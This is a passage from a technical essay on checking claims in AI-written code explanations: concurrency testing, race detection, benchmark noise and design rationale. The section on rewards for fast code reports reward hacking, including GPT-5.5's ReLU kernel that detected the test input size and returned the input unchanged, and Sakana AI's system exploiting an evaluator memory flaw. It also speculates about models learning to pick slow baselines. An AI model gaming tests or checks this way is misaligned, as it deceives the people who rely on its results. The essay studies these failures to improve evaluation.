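Unlike the rule of three, the PCT bound doesn't depend on the test machine's usual timing, but it does depend on the bug's depth. A bug of depth 3 could easily remain after 598 clean runs, because the guaranteed chance of finding it is only 1/20,000 per run. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of finding it would take about 60,000 runs. The 95% is the chance of finding a bug if there is one, not the chance that the code is correct.

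The test's input and checks matter too. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) describes this kind of testing as a search over the interleavings of a fixed input. If the two threads ask for different items, no schedule will make them load the same price twice. If the test doesn't count the loads or compare the results, it can trigger the double load and still pass.

Some tools search schedules systematically instead. Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues describe one, CHESS, in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*. In Burckhardt and colleagues' comparison, CHESS took about 200 and 1,000 runs to find two bugs that PCT found on its 6th and 35th runs. The Linux kernel paper also reports that randomised methods tend to do better on large programs. But random choice alone doesn't guarantee much. The method in *Testing Concurrent Java Programs using Randomized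 Scheduling* gives every reachable deadlock and assertion violation a non-zero chance of appearing, though that chance can be too small to matter in practice.

Li and colleagues built Fray to make controlled scheduling work on ordinary Java programs. They ran it on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects (Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava). It found 18 concurrency bugs, which could make 371 of the tests fail under particular interleavings. This is encouraging for a reward pipeline, because Fray doesn't need specially written tests. But a test still needs an assertion that the bug would violate, unless the bug causes a crash or deadlock.

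### Race detectors, model checkers and types

A data race can be easier to detect than the failure it causes. ThreadSanitizer, a tool for C, C++ and several other languages, monitors memory accesses and synchronisation while a program runs. It reports two conflicting accesses if no synchronisation orders them, even if they did no harm in that run. It misses races in code that didn't run, and it can miss a race if a lock happened to order the accesses in that run but might not in another. *Dynamic Race Detection With O(1) Samples* (2025) uses the name predictive analysis for newer methods that look for such races by analysing other possible orders of the recorded events, without rerunning the program.

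Static analysers such as RacerD look for races by reading the code, so they can cover paths that no test runs. But they have to approximate what the program might do, and *ConFL* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often produce many false positives, so a warning from one is weak grounds for rejecting a claim. Neither ThreadSanitizer nor a correct static race detector would report the double load, because it doesn't involve a data race.

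Model checkers can give stronger evidence. Java PathFinder runs a program on its own virtual machine and systematically explores the possible interleavings. If it finishes, it can show that a particular test program never deadlocks or violates its assertions. This should be feasible for two calls to `get` with a simple replacement for the database. Extending the result to any number of threads takes a separate argument. Larger programs have so many states that users have to limit the search, which may then miss an error. Java PathFinder also needs handwritten substitutes for some library code, which restricts the programs it can handle.

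A linearizability tester, such as Lincheck for Java, checks one meaning of thread safety. It runs operations at the same time and checks whether running them one at a time, in some order, could produce the same results. It could catch the double load if the two calls returned different prices. If both returned 499 and the tester compared prices by value, it would miss the extra query.

Type systems can settle some claims without running anything. In Rust, a type is `Send` if a program can safely move its values to another thread, and `Sync` if several threads can safely share references to a value. The compiler uses these properties to reject code that could cause a data race. The guarantee covers every input and every interleaving, as long as any code marked `unsafe`, where programmers take responsibility for some of the rules themselves, is correct. For a Rust version of `PriceCache`, a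 test writer could write:

```rust
fn can_share<T: Sync>() {}
fn check() { can_share::<PriceCache>(); }
```

The check compiles only if `PriceCache` is `Sync`, so a compile failure is evidence against the claim. A pipeline that ignores tests that don't compile, as Kang and colleagues' did, would discard that evidence. If the check compiles, `PriceCache` may still load a price twice or deadlock, because `Send` and `Sync` don't rule out either.

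### Nondeterminism and flaky tests

Thread-safe code doesn't have to be deterministic. Two threads can safely add items to a shared queue in either order, for instance. Nor does nondeterminism require threads:

- Like Python's sets of strings, the sets that Java's `Set.of` creates can change their order each time the program starts.
- Floating-point addition rounds its results, so the order of the additions matters. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a parallel program adds up partial sums as its threads finish, the last digits can vary.
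- A function that reads the clock can return the same result all day and a different one after midnight.
- A function that uses random numbers may give the same result every time if the caller fixes the seed, which is the starting value of the random generator.

Whether a difference in output counts against a claim of determinism depends on what the claim holds fixed. "The same seed gives the same output" is a much clearer claim than "the function is deterministic". The test writer also has to decide what counts as the same output. *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code* (Singh, Guha and colleagues, 2026) shows a test that accepts a parallel calculation if it differs from the sequential result by less than 0.000001. An exact comparison could reject a correct program because of rounding.

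Determinism is a hyperproperty, so a test has to compare runs. Thousands of calls in one process make a poor comparison if the hash seed, the date and the number of threads stay the same. It is more informative to do a few runs in new processes and vary everything that, according to the claim, doesn't matter.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Li and colleagues found many discussions in Kafka's issue tracker of flaky tests caused by concurrency. If a test both passes and fails, something must have varied between runs, but the source could be in the code, the test or the environment. Several passes in a row don't show that the test is stable.

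A single failure caused by the code is enough to refute C3, because C3 is a claim about every interleaving. Developers often rerun a failed test and accept a later pass, which makes sense if a slow network caused the failure but would hide evidence against C3. If a double load made the test fail in one run out of ten, a pipeline that allowed three attempts would still report a pass 99.9% of the time. Fray can help show that the code caused a failure by replaying the interleaving that failed. The replay is reliable only if the program has no other source of nondeterminism, such as the clock.

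### How well models write and judge concurrent code

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to solve 115 concurrency problems in Java. They based 43 problems on a textbook and used a model to write the other 72 as variations, which they checked by hand. A solution counted as correct if it compiled, ran more than one thread, and Java PathFinder found no errors in it, such as deadlocks, data races or uncaught exceptions. To keep the search manageable, they set a time limit and a maximum depth of ten times what the reference solution needed.

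GPT-5 did best, solving 77.4% of the problems on the first attempt and 91.3% within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.8% on the first attempt and Gemini 3 Pro 66.1%. Newer models may do considerably better. The results also cast more doubt on rewards based on similarity to reference code. Zephyr 7B solved only 3.5% of the problems on the first attempt, but its programs scored 0.53 on CodeBLEU, which measures that similarity, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.

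Huang and colleagues checked 115 of the programs that had passed and confirmed that 106 were correct. In one of the others, each thread created its own object, so the threads shared nothing and Java PathFinder had no interaction to examine. A test for C3 would have the same flaw if it gave each thread its own `PriceCache`. The audit covered only programs that had passed, so it doesn't show how many correct programs the method rejected. The researchers counted crashes of Java PathFinder itself as failures, although they acknowledge that such results may be inconclusive.

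The checks in *CONCUR* also miss a problem that matters for C3. A program in which two threads ask `PriceCache` for an existing price would pass, because the double load causes no deadlock, data race or exception. To detect the double load, Java PathFinder would need an assertion about the number of loads or the prices returned.

Judging existing code is closer to what a reward for explanations requires. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 500 tasks based on C programs from a software verification competition. In 100 of the tasks, the model had to decide whether the program had a data race, and half of those programs did. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the models, which answered without extended reasoning.

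| Model | Programs without a data race | Programs with a data race | Programs of 101–400 lines with a data race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.0% | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 94.0% | 74.0% | 62.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96.5% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.0% | 37.0% | 0% |

Several models recognised race-free programs well but missed many races, especially in longer programs. Judging by its percentages, the last column covers only about eight programs, so it is imprecise. If a reward relied on Mistral Large 3 to judge claims that a program had no data races, it would accept 96.5% of the true claims and 45.5% of the false ones. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, it would accept only 3.5% of the false ones. All of these programs were single files of at most 400 lines, so even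 the best results may not carry over to large projects.

Bayer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the reasons for the errors. In about half of the missed data races, the tested model had overlooked the situation that triggers the race. In another 35%, it had identified the problem but dismissed it, often on the grounds that the program would work in practice. Some of those dismissals may be reasonable engineering judgments, but the question was whether the program had a data race, which the prompt defined explicitly. These percentages are only a rough guide because the classifier was one of the models under test.

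Bayer and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 3,208 records of bugs found by a program-analysis tool. With extended reasoning, the trained model detected 69.0% of the data races, up from 57.5% for the original model without extended reasoning. This increase wasn't statistically significant, and accuracy on race-free programs fell from 83.0% to 76.0%. Some of the fall may reflect unfinished answers, which the researchers counted as errors.

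Finding a known bug is a different task from deciding whether there is one, and a reward pipeline has no bug report to start from. Shao and colleagues gave a model a bug report and a structured summary of how a project's threads share data, and asked it to rank the methods most likely to contain the bug. The system achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.503. It would have scored 1 if a faulty method always came first, and 0.5 if the highest-ranked faulty method always came second.

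Singh and colleagues trained models to predict what ThreadSanitizer would report, so that a coding agent could get feedback on code that is incomplete or hard to run. They generated parallel programs, ran the tool on them, and had another model write reasoning that led from each program to the tool's result. After training on 27,000 such examples, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.3% to 72.8% at predicting whether programs in a benchmark of about 200 contained a data race, and a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.4% to 75.2%. When they trained the smaller model on the results alone, without the reasoning, it reached only 64.4%.

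An accuracy of about 75% may be useful for suggesting what to fix, but it would make a noisy reward, and running ThreadSanitizer is likely to be better wherever the code can run. The training data also inherits the tool's limits, so the model learned to call a program race-free if its race didn't show up when the researchers ran it. Even a perfect prediction of ThreadSanitizer's output would not reveal the double load in a C++ version of `PriceCache`, because there would be no data race to report.

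## Claims about speed that depend on the hardware

C4, the claim that `PriceCache` is faster than a synchronized `HashMap`, doesn't specify the machine, the workload, or other test conditions, and changing these can reverse the result.

| What C4 leaves out | Why it can change the result | One way to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and cores | With few cores, few threads run at once, so they seldom compete for a lock | A named 32-core server |
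| Workload | Competition for the lock depends on the number of threads, the mix of reads and writes, and how often the table already holds the price | 16 threads reading stored prices |
| Exact baseline | A lock around each table operation lets database queries overlap, but a lock around the whole of `get` does not | `Collections.synchronizedMap`, which locks each operation |
| Runtime version | Java releases differ in how they compile code and handle locks | A named Java release |
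| Warm-up | Java starts by interpreting code and compiles the busiest parts later | Discard the first ten seconds |
| Measure | One table may finish more calls per second while the other has a shorter worst delay | Total time for ten million calls |
| Size of the effect | A gain of 0.1% and a gain of 50% both count as "faster" | At least 10% |

Some choices make the claim true but unimportant. Suppose one call in a hundred finds no stored price and has to query the database, which takes 5 milliseconds. The average call then spends 50 microseconds on the database. If `ConcurrentHashMap` saved 100 nanoseconds per call, the average call would be about 0.2% faster. A benchmark that replaced `load` with a method that returns immediately could show a large speedup that users of the class would not notice.

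Even with all the conditions fixed, the obvious test is a poor one:

```java
assertTrue(seconds(concurrentTable) < seconds(synchronizedTable));
```

If the two tables were equally fast, the claim would be false but would still pass this test and earn credit about half the time.

### Growth, operation counts and elapsed time

Only some claims about speed depend on the hardware. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to N. One uses a loop, and the other calculates N(N+1)/2. An explanation could state that the formula takes constant time however large N is, that it avoids N additions, or that it finishes sooner.

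"Constant time" is a claim about asymptotic complexity, which describes how the amount of work grows with the input. Formally, the work f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that

f(n) ≤ c · g(n) for every n ≥ n₀.

No finite set of timings can refute such a claim, because n₀ might be larger than any input anyone has tried. The best evidence is an argument from the source code, with timings as a check. The definition also ignores constant factors, so it can't settle C4. Both tables look up an entry in constant time on average, but one could still be ten times slower than the other.

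A claim about the number of operations is much better suited to an executable test than a claim about speed. A test can replace an operation with a version that counts its calls, as the test for the double load did, and one run can refute the claim on any machine. In concurrent code, the count may vary with the order of the threads' steps. For C4, one useful claim of this kind is that reading a stored price takes no lock, which Java's documentation specifies for `ConcurrentHashMap`. This is a reason the table might be faster, but it doesn't imply that the table is faster.

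That leaves elapsed time, which is what most people mean by "faster". The only way to measure it directly is to time the code. With N = 1, the loop and the formula would probably take about the same time, and some compilers can replace the loop with the formula anyway.

### Noise and bias in timings

The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, because other programs compete for the processor and its clock speed changes. Shypula and colleagues measured this variation by using the benchmarking tool Hyperfine to compare 500 pairs of identical programs. The average speedup should have been 1, but it was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36. In the top 5% of pairs, one program appeared to be 1.91 times as fast as its copy.

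Part of the excess over 1 probably comes from using an ordinary average. If one comparison gives a ratio of 2 and another gives 1/2, the errors cancel, but the ratios average 1.25. The geometric mean, √(2 × 1/2), is 1, which makes it a better way to average speed ratios.

Measurement noise is more misleading when someone keeps the best of several attempts. If one measurement in twenty shows a large false speedup, then eight attempts include at least one such measurement 34% of the time. Reinforcement learning on measured speed can also reward luck, because it favours attempts that scored well.

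Repeating a measurement averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, which favours one program in every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues showed how easily bias arises in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009). They compared the C compiler gcc's O2 setting with O3, which adds further optimisations. They then varied two details that should have been irrelevant: the order in which compiled files are joined into a program (the link order), and the total size of the environment variables, which are text settings the operating system passes to every program. Both details change where code or data sits in memory, and processors run some arrangements faster than others.

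Adding text to an environment variable that the program never used could reverse the conclusion about whether O3 made the program faster. For the lbm benchmark, O3 ranged from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. Link order reversed the conclusion for five of the twelve benchmarks on one machine. The researchers ran each configuration several times on lightly loaded machines, and the confidence intervals were narrow in the results they plotted in detail. More runs in the same set-up would have narrowed the intervals further without correcting the error.

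Averaging over all twelve benchmarks did not solve the problem either, because the average speedup still varied by 7% across 66 memory arrangements. The median speedup claimed in the papers that Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed was only 10%.

They propose two remedies, randomising the set-up and causal analysis. To randomise the set-up, they measured a benchmark called perlbench in 484 combinations of link order and environment size, and estimated the speedup from O3 at 1.007, plus or minus 0.003. Causal analysis means changing the suspected cause directly and seeing whether the effect changes as expected. When they fixed the starting address of the stack (the memory that holds a program's local variables), the environment size no longer affected the speedup for any benchmark except perlbench, which copies the environment variables into another part of its memory.

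Curtsinger and Berger (2013) automated the randomisation in *STABILIZER*. They point out that a compiled program is a single sample from the possible memory arrangements, however many times it runs. Their tool moves a program's functions and stack data to random places every half second and puts new objects in random places too. Each run then averages over many arrangements, so run times tend to follow a normal distribution, which suits standard statistical tests. The tool itself slowed programs by a median of 6.7%.

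With this tool, they compared O3 with O2 in a different compiler, LLVM. The difference was statistically significant for 9 of 18 benchmarks, and in three of those nine O3 made the program slower. Across the whole suite, the p-value was 0.264, so they could not distinguish the effect of O3 from noise, though this doesn't prove that O3 has no effect. In their abstract, they call the improvement from O1 to O2 significant, but its p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

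All of these experiments used older processors and compiled languages such as C, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to `PriceCache`. Java places code and objects in memory while the program runs. Starting a new process for each measurement therefore samples some of the variation in placement, although the tester doesn't control it.

### The same claim on two machines

A ratio of two execution times needs a confidence interval to be informative. In *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, Kalibera and Jones (2020) reviewed 122 research papers on programming languages and systems and found that 65 reported a performance change as such a ratio. Almost none of those 65 mentioned the ratio's uncertainty.

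For C4, a tester could measure both tables in each of 20 rounds, starting a new process for each measurement and choosing the order at random. Running them close together exposes both to slow changes, such as a rise in temperature. Fixing the machine's clock speed and assigning threads to particular cores reduces noise further but makes the result more specific to that configuration.

If hᵢ is the time for the synchronized `HashMap` in round i and cᵢ the time for the `ConcurrentHashMap`, let

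dᵢ = ln(hᵢ / cᵢ).

With d̄ as the mean of the 20 values and s as their standard deviation, the estimated ratio is exp(d̄), and a 95% confidence interval is

exp(d̄ ± 2.09 · s / √20).

The factor 2.09 comes from Student's t distribution for 20 values. A ratio above 1 favours C4. The figures below are invented, but they show how the result could depend on the machine.

| Machine | s | Ratio | 95% interval | "Faster" | "At least 10% faster" |
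|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cores | 0.12 | 1.25 | 1.18 to 1.32 | Supported | Supported |
| 2 cores | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.93 to 1.02 | Undecided | Contradicted |

On the 32-core machine, many threads can reach the single lock at once and have to queue, but on the 2-core machine they rarely collide, and the simpler table does less work. The second interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with either table being slightly faster. If the estimate stayed at 0.97, about 45 rounds would narrow the interval enough to exclude 1. But 20 rounds are enough to reject the stronger claim that `ConcurrentHashMap` is at least 10% faster on the 2-core machine, because the whole interval lies below 1.10.

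A pipeline would give C4 no credit if it ran its tests on the 2-core machine and full credit if it ran them on the 32-core machine. Over many examples, training could teach the model which speed claims hold on the machine that runs the tests, and the model might then repeat those claims to people who use different machines.

### Substitutes for a real machine

Timing on real hardware is noisy and specific to that hardware, so researchers also use other measures. Each of these leaves out something that C4 might depend on.

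| Substitute | Advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated processor | Gives the same time on every run | Behaviour of any processor other than the simulated one |
| Instruction count | Varies much less than time | Most of the time spent waiting for memory or locks |
| Fitted growth curve | Describes a trend across input sizes or thread counts | Changes outside the measured range |
| Panel of several machines | Gives real times in several settings | Every setting outside the panel |

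Shypula and colleagues built PIE, a dataset of more than 77,000 pairs of slower and faster C++ programs. They timed the programs in gem5, a detailed processor simulator, which they configured to imitate an Intel Skylake chip. This took more than 42.8 million simulations. A deterministic program takes the same simulated time on every run, so two identical programs cannot appear to differ in speed by chance.

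A simulator can still be biased. Mytkowicz and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on m5, a predecessor of gem5, and found that changing only the link order made the speedup of the bzip2 benchmark vary between 0.8 and 1.1. Repeating a simulation would not reveal this bias, because every run uses the same memory layout. A tester has to change the layout deliberately to detect it.

An instruction count would be a particularly poor check of C4. A thread waiting for a lock may execute hardly any instructions, so the count can miss the delay that `ConcurrentHashMap` is supposed to avoid. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) re-evaluated techniques for improving code written by language models. In about half the cases, techniques meant to make code more efficient reduced its execution time without improving its instruction count. Some of those gains may be real, for example from better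 use of memory, and others may be noise, but the instruction count alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Growth curves can support claims about growth, but extending them beyond the range of the data is risky. Singh and colleagues describe a parallel program whose threads spent 96% of their time on useful work with 4 threads, 76% with 16 and 44% with 64. A curve through these three points would predict a further fall at 128 threads, but the measured figure was 47%.

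Because such measurements depend on the environment, Singh and colleagues trained models to predict them for two programs at a time, using results obtained under similar conditions. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 58.6%, still too low for its predictions to replace a benchmark in a reward.

Since C4 doesn't specify a machine, the most direct response is to test it on a panel of machines. But if C4 holds on three machines out of five, a reward designer has to decide whether that deserves full credit, partial credit or none. The fraction 3/5 is the probability that C4 holds on a user's machine only if the panel represents the machines that people use.

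### Rewards for fast code

Benchmarks that score models on the speed of the code they write show that making speed a target can cause problems. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 250 PyTorch machine-learning programs and asked models to write faster GPU kernels for them, which are programs that run many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Their main measure, fast_p, is the percentage of generated kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the original, so with p = 1 any speedup counts.

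*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on these problems and found that the standard scores were inflated. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and its fastest correct kernel was counted. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the standard rules but 0.88 after two corrections, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Newer models may do better.

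One correction was to turn on TF32 in the baseline. TF32 is a mode on recent Nvidia GPUs that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and a single line of code turns it on in PyTorch. The standard baseline left it off, so a generated kernel that merely used TF32 seemed to be a major improvement. With the correction, GPT-5.5's average speedup on problems that chain several operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88.

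The other correction was to the correctness tests, which used only numbers between 0 and 1. One problem asked for a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote one that detected the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged. This gave the right answer on every test and scored a speedup of 374. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs exposed most shortcuts of this kind.

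The researchers then looked for remaining exploits among the 453 kernels that still appeared to beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the source code and both flagged the same six kernels as suspicious. The researchers judged four of these to be real exploits. Those four disappeared when the researchers regenerated the kernels without showing the test inputs to the models that wrote them. One or both reviewers may have missed other exploits.

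Despite the corrected average of 0.88, GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 53% of all the problems. When the researchers switched to BF16, a number format in which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 reached an average speedup of 1.63 on the problems that chain several operations. On the same type of GPU, then, the claim that its kernels are faster than PyTorch on these problems was true in one number format and false in another.

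The timer can also be at fault. A program normally hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the evaluation code stops the clock as soon as the work is handed over, it measures only the time taken to request the work. The usual fix is to wait until the GPU has finished all its work before reading the clock. Zhang and colleagues mention KernelArena, a catalogue of exploits that includes attacks on timing.

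A kernel can also look fast because it reuses an answer left in memory. If the evaluation code calculates the correct result first and then releases the memory, a kernel that does no work may receive the same memory with the answer still in it. Evaluators can prevent this by overwriting the memory or by running the kernel before the reference program. In February 2025, Sakana AI acknowledged that its kernel-writing system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The company said it had since made the evaluation more robust.

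Stricter testing solves only some of these problems. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a version of the KernelBench procedure with 32 warm-up runs instead of 1, 128 timed runs instead of 10, and a tolerance for numerical error that is 100 times smaller. These changes should reduce noise and catch imprecise kernels, but they would not correct a slow baseline, and the ReLU shortcut would still pass if every test input were positive.

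Even when the timing is reliable, a speedup may not be meaningful. Shypula and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on fast programs from the PIE dataset and on synthetic examples. The best of the model's eight attempts at each program gave an average speedup of 6.86 in the simulator, compared with 3.66 for the human edits. The researchers examined 120 of the model's edits and found that 10 were faster because they used smaller arrays. Such programs may fail on inputs larger than those in the tests.

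Results from larger software projects are less encouraging. Kadam evaluated thirteen current models on a set of benchmarks that included GSO and SWE-fficiency, which ask coding agents to speed up existing software. More capable models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. A current model's general ability is therefore weak evidence that its claims about speed are right.

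A model that explains code can't exploit a reward by changing the program under test, as a model that writes code can, but it can choose what to compare the program with. "Faster than searching a list from the beginning" is true of almost any lookup table with many entries, and a benchmark would confirm it by a wide margin. If this claim earned as much reward as a comparison with a realistic alternative, the model could learn to pick slow baselines. Its speed claims would then be accurate but wouldn't help anyone choose between tables.

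## Claims about design rationale and the author's intent

C5 states that the author of `PriceCache` chose `ConcurrentHashMap` to avoid lock contention. It combines two claims that need different evidence:

- C5a: Threads spend less time waiting for locks with `ConcurrentHashMap` than with a synchronized `HashMap`.
- C5b: The author chose `ConcurrentHashMap` for that reason.

C5a is a technical premise that, like C4, a benchmark can measure for a specified setting. C5b is a historical claim about a decision, and it can be true or false regardless of the benchmark result.

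| | The map reduces waiting | The map makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The author chose it for that reason | The decision was sound | The author was mistaken about the benefit |
| The author chose it for another reason | The benefit is real, but the author wasn't aiming for it | The explanation is wrong on both points |

A benchmark that refutes C5a therefore doesn't settle C5b, because programmers sometimes optimise code that was never slow. If a benchmark supports C5a, C5b becomes slightly more plausible, since competent authors often aim for real benefits, but the benchmark can't rule out other reasons.

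C6, the claim that the author meant prices never to expire, splits in the same way. C6a is that prices never expire. Nothing in the class removes an entry, which supports C6a. But `map` is not private, so another class in the same package could empty it, and a careful checker would search the package too.

C6b is the claim that the author intended prices never to expire. An author who forgot about expiry, or planned to add it later, intended neither that prices expire nor that they last forever. Kang and colleagues expected tests to miss errors about intent like this.

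### Several histories for one program

Many different decisions could have led to the same line of `PriceCache`. Each might leave a different trace outside the code.

| Possible reason for `ConcurrentHashMap` | Record that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Threads were queuing for a shared lock | An earlier issue with measurements of the waits |
| A plain `HashMap` was losing entries when several threads used it | A bug report about missing prices |
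| The team requires concurrent collections for all shared data | A style guide that predates the class |
| The author copied the class from another project | An older, nearly identical file |
| Habit | Probably none |

Some of these can be true together, because an author can have two reasons at once, but others conflict. If the author copied the class without thinking about locks, C5b is false, even though avoiding contention would have been a good reason.

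Philosophers distinguish a justifying reason, which counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, which is why someone actually did it. A language model can often work out a justifying reason from the code and its general knowledge of programming. According to C5b, this reason was also the motivating one.

Documentation can describe a design process that never happened. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argue that nobody derives a program step by step from its requirements. Customers rarely know everything they want at the start, designers discover details as they build, and people favour ideas or code they already have. Parnas and Clements still recommend writing the documentation as if the process had been rational, much as mathematicians publish a tidy proof instead of their false starts.

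This helps maintainers, who need to know why the design makes sense. It also means that a well-written design document can be weak evidence of what the designer was thinking. Parnas and Clements also advise designers to record the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and this advice is more useful for checking C5b.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argues that the most important product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which he calls a theory, and he doubts how much of it documents can preserve. Someone who has this theory can explain why each part of the program is the way it is and judge how to change it.

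Naur describes a team that took over a compiler with its full source code, its documentation, and advice from the original team. Several of the new team's proposed extensions ignored facilities already in the compiler's design, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The original team spotted the problem at once. If Naur is right, some true claims about a program's rationale have no adequate written record, and nobody can check them once the programmers have left.

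### Records and testimony

Developers write down some of their reasons. They attach a commit message to each recorded change and discuss bugs and requests in issues. A pull request proposes a change and usually includes a discussion of it, and reviewers may comment on particular lines.

An issue filed before the change is strong evidence of a motive, because nobody could have written it to justify the change afterwards. A comment added a year later may only be a plausible reconstruction. The record also has to concern the decision in question. "Add a price cache because the product page is slow" explains why the cache exists, but not why it uses `ConcurrentHashMap`.

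Tests can also be evidence of intent. Suppose the author wrote a test that stores a price, moves the clock forward a year and checks that the same price comes back. Whether the test passes bears on C6a. Its existence bears on C6b, because the author wrote it and so someone wanted this behaviour. A test that EvoSuite generated from the code's own behaviour would not show this.

The author's testimony is the most direct evidence of intent, but people forget and may give the reason that sounds best. An answer from the week of the decision deserves more weight than one from five years later. Asking authors is also impractical when a pipeline has to check thousands of explanations.

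### How often developers record their reasons

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, measured how much of this evidence exists for 63 commits from five Java projects (Spring Boot, Dubbo, OkHttp, JUnit4 and Retrofit). They used a taxonomy that Al Safwan and colleagues developed from earlier literature and from surveys and interviews with practitioners. It divides the rationale for a code change into 15 components.

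Sun and colleagues set aside six of these. Version-control data already supplies five: the committer, time, location, modifications and explanation of modifications. The sixth, benefits, was too hard to separate from need. The table shows the other nine, with example questions about `PriceCache`.

| Component | Question about `PriceCache` | Commits with a documented answer (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
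| Goal | What was the change meant to achieve? | 61 |
| Need | Why did anyone want it? | 34 |
| Alternatives | Which other designs did the developers consider? | 9 |
| Selected alternative | Which of the designs under discussion did they adopt? | 4 |
| Validation | What evidence did they have that it worked? | 2 |
| Side effects | Did they do anything about outdated prices? | 2 |
| Maturity stage | Was this a first version or a finished one? | 1 |
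| Constraints | Did anything, such as a memory limit, restrict the design? | 0 |
| Dependency | Did the change rely on another change? | 0 |

C5b belongs mainly under "need", which in this study includes the reason for implementing a change in a particular way. A record of the alternatives would also help, because it might show whether the author considered a synchronized `HashMap`.

The researchers collected 339 artifacts, such as commit messages, issues and code comments, and judged 291 of them relevant. Two annotators then labelled the sentences by component over six rounds. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.79 as they refined the rules, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotating the sentences and writing reference summaries took about 83 hours, so this kind of checking takes a lot of work even for 63 commits.

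Only 253 of the 2,602 sentences in the relevant artifacts contained any rationale. The next table shows where the annotators found it.

| Artifact | Artifacts with any rationale | Sentences on need | Sentences on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 61 of 63 | 14 | 0 |
| Pull requests | 42 of 49 | 28 | 5 |
| Issues | 18 of 24 | 39 | 12 |
| Method documentation | 6 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Code reviews | 2 of 14 | 0 | 3 |
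| Class documentation | 3 of 57 | 1 | 0 |
| Comments inside the code | 3 of 68 | 1 | 0 |

A model that explains code often sees only the source file, where developers rarely recorded the need for these changes. Some comments may have explained older decisions that the study did not cover. Still, if the model saw only the code, any reason it attributes to the author is probably a guess.

Commit messages are a better source for a change's goal than for the need behind it. They documented the need for only 10 of the 63 commits, and for another 24 the need appeared only in other artifacts. For example, a commit to OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, removed support for ALPN, which lets a client tell a server which protocols it supports. The commit message gave the goal, "Dropping ALPN support", but no reason.

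According to the class documentation, Android 4.4 had a concurrency bug. According to two issues, one of the calls involved was not thread-safe and could crash the program. One of the issues also included workarounds that developers had considered using until a fix in Android became widely available. Nothing in these records supports the idea that the developers removed ALPN because few servers used it, though someone who saw only the code change might suggest that reason because it fits the code.

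### Argus and the risk of supplying a missing reason

Sun and colleagues also built Argus, a tool that finds and summarises recorded reasons. It collects the artifacts linked to a commit, then uses a language model to label sentences that express the goal, need or alternatives, and to summarise each of these components. They used o4-mini, a 2025 model, and labelled each sentence by majority vote over three runs.

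On 50 commits not used to develop the prompts, Argus had a recall of 93.2% but a precision of only 51.4% against the annotators' labels. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's counts, show how often Argus wrote a summary for a component that the annotators had not found.

| Component | Precision | Recall | Commits where annotators found none | Commits among these where Argus wrote one |
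|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6% | 95.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Need | 39.2% | 91.1% | 25 | 9 |
| Alternatives | 15.4% | 80.0% | 45 | 9 |

High recall suits a tool that helps developers search, since they can ignore irrelevant sentences. False positives are more serious when checking a claim, because they can make an undocumented reason look documented.

Many errors arose because the model treated any nearby problem as the reason for the change. In one Spring Boot issue, a developer complained that debug mode was not logging certain messages. The model labelled this complaint as the need for a commit whose purpose was to remove an unnecessary package. In the OkHttp discussion, it labelled a suggested workaround as an alternative, although the app already contained it, according to the next sentence.

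Newer models did not solve the problem. With the same prompt, precision was 42.3% for GPT-5.2 and 29.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Adapting the prompt to each model raised these figures to 52.4% and 32.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may read too much into sentences that only give context. A model that does this would also be more likely to invent a reason when explaining code.

### Linux commit messages

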